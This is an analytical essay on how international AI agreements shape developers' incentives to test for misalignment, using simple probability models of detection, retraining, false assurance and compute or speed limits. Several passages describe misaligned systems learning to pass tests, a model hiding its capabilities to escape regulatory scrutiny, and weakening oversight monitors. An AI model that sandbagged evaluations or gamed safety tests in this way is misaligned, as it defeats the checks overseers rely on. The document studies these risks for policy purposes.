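Developers can keep looking for misalignment after deployment, often by having another AI model review an agent's actions and written reasoning. This can limit the harm from a misaligned system that passed its tests. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

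### Reasons not to look

An agreement could also lower d. If a developer has to stop when it finds a dangerous fault, it has a reason not to look for one.

Whether this happens depends on how the agreement restrains the developer. Suppose the programme head thinks her system carries a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe, and another month of testing could reveal that the true figure is 30 per cent. If she expects the rival to go first, her acceptance threshold is 60 per cent, so the extra month would be wasted because she would deploy whatever the test found.

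Now suppose she trusts an agreement completely, and her threshold falls to 0.05. The test could then change her decision, so her trust in the agreement gives her a reason to test for misalignment.

A rule that only forbids her to deploy systems she finds dangerous has the opposite effect. If she still expects the rival to go first, she would want to deploy at a risk of 30 per cent, and the rule would stop her only if she knew the system was dangerous, so she does better by not testing it. A developer that would have stopped anyway loses nothing by testing, so the rule most discourages testing among the developers it most needs to restrain.

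If such a rule lowered a to 0.1 but also lowered d from 0.5 to 0.4, the total would be 0.192. That is still better than the 0.24 without an agreement, but the drop in d would remove more than a third of the benefit. The rule would do more harm than good only if d fell below about 0.22.

There is some evidence that developers face this kind of incentive. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of priorities in AI safety research, notes that developers can gain by understating their models' capabilities to meet regulatory standards, and suggests that they may therefore invest too little in finding hidden capabilities. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that a developer that evaluates its own models has a commercial incentive to deploy them, and that its staff tend to test for the failures they can imagine. Neither paper shows that a developer has deliberately avoided a test to escape a rule.

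One solution is to forbid deployment until a developer has shown that its system is safe. The developer would then no longer benefit from remaining ignorant of misalignment, but it would still benefit from choosing an easy test. The parties would therefore have to agree on the tests or have someone else choose them.

When outside testing is voluntary, a developer can skip it. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, the first time the company had done so. That doesn't mean Anthropic was avoiding bad news.

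Outside reviewers also need enough access to find something the developer missed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. The METR reviewers expect different terms in future, after Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators more access.

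### When a passed test makes people less careful

A passed test is reassuring only if the test catches most misaligned systems. If 30 per cent of systems are misaligned (M = 0.3) and the test catches half of those (d = 0.5), about 18 per cent of the systems that pass are misaligned, assuming that every aligned system passes. To bring that share below 5 per cent, the test would have to catch about 88 per cent of misaligned systems.

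The formula also assumes that a developer abandons a system that fails, but the developer would probably retrain it and test it again. If each attempt has the same independent chance of producing a misaligned system, and the developer deploys the first one that passes, the chance that it deploys a misaligned system is 18 per cent. If retraining only teaches misaligned systems to pass the test, the chance is the full 30 per cent.

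A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog warns that developers who repeatedly rely on the same tests start to select for systems that pass them, which makes the tests less informative. The post recommends several different safeguards, in the hope that no system could get past all of them at once.

A shared test under an international agreement could make the problem worse, because every developer would be training systems that had to pass it. Two independent tests that each catch half of misaligned systems would together catch 75 per cent, but if both miss the same kinds of misalignment, the second adds nothing. The parties might do better to share what they learn about failures but keep several different tests, including some that developers have not seen.

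False assurance does the most damage when people give up other precautions. Suppose developers who are unsure about their systems restrict what they can do, which prevents serious harm from half of the misaligned ones. Without an agreement, the chance of serious harm is half of 0.24, or 0.12. If an agreement lowers a to 0.1 but a passed test persuades everyone to remove the restrictions, the chance rises to 0.165, even though fewer misaligned systems are deployed.

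A developer can also change how it uses a system after testing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the example of a system that people assess with restricted access and later connect to more powerful tools. An agreement would need to specify which changes require a new test. Otherwise, a developer could pass with a limited version and deploy something much more dangerous.

### Limits that also bind systems that look safe

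A rule that stops only systems found to be dangerous will not stop one whose danger has gone undetected. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) explains that a model able to hide its capabilities could avoid the extra scrutiny that many regulations impose above a capability threshold. A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) addresses the same concern with safeguards that do not depend on how capable the system appears to be.

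Limits on computing power or on the speed of development can apply to a system whether or not anyone has detected misalignment in it. For example, inspectors can enforce a cap on a training run without knowing anything about the system's aims. A low enough cap might also keep systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, even if some of them are misaligned.

Suppose a developer would normally deploy two new systems a year, and the chances that they are misaligned are independent. These are its chances of deploying at least one misaligned system during the year:

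| Rule | Chance |
|---|---|
| No agreement | 42% |
| Developers stop most systems found to be misaligned (a = 0.1) | 30% |
| A speed limit allows one new system a year (a = 0.6) | 24% |
| Both | 17% |

In this example the speed limit helps more than the rule about known dangers, even though it leaves developers as willing as before to accept a risk they know about. But the limit only delays the second system. If researchers learn nothing during the delay, that system will be just as likely to be misaligned.

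Such limits are also harder to accept because they delay safe systems as well as dangerous ones. With M at 0.3, seven in ten of the systems they delay would have been aligned. A government that thinks its own system is safe may sign a rule that stops only dangerous systems, since it does not expect to be affected, but a speed limit requires it to give something up immediately.

A fixed cap on computing power also weakens as algorithms improve. Carlsmith calculates that if the leader paused and algorithms kept improving at recent rates, a secret project with a tenth of the computing power could match the leader's systems in a little over two years.

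Carlsmith thinks limits on computing power could probably prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he doubts they could do so for decades. When the limits end, someone will still have to decide whether the next system is safe, and that decision will depend on how much safety tests have improved.
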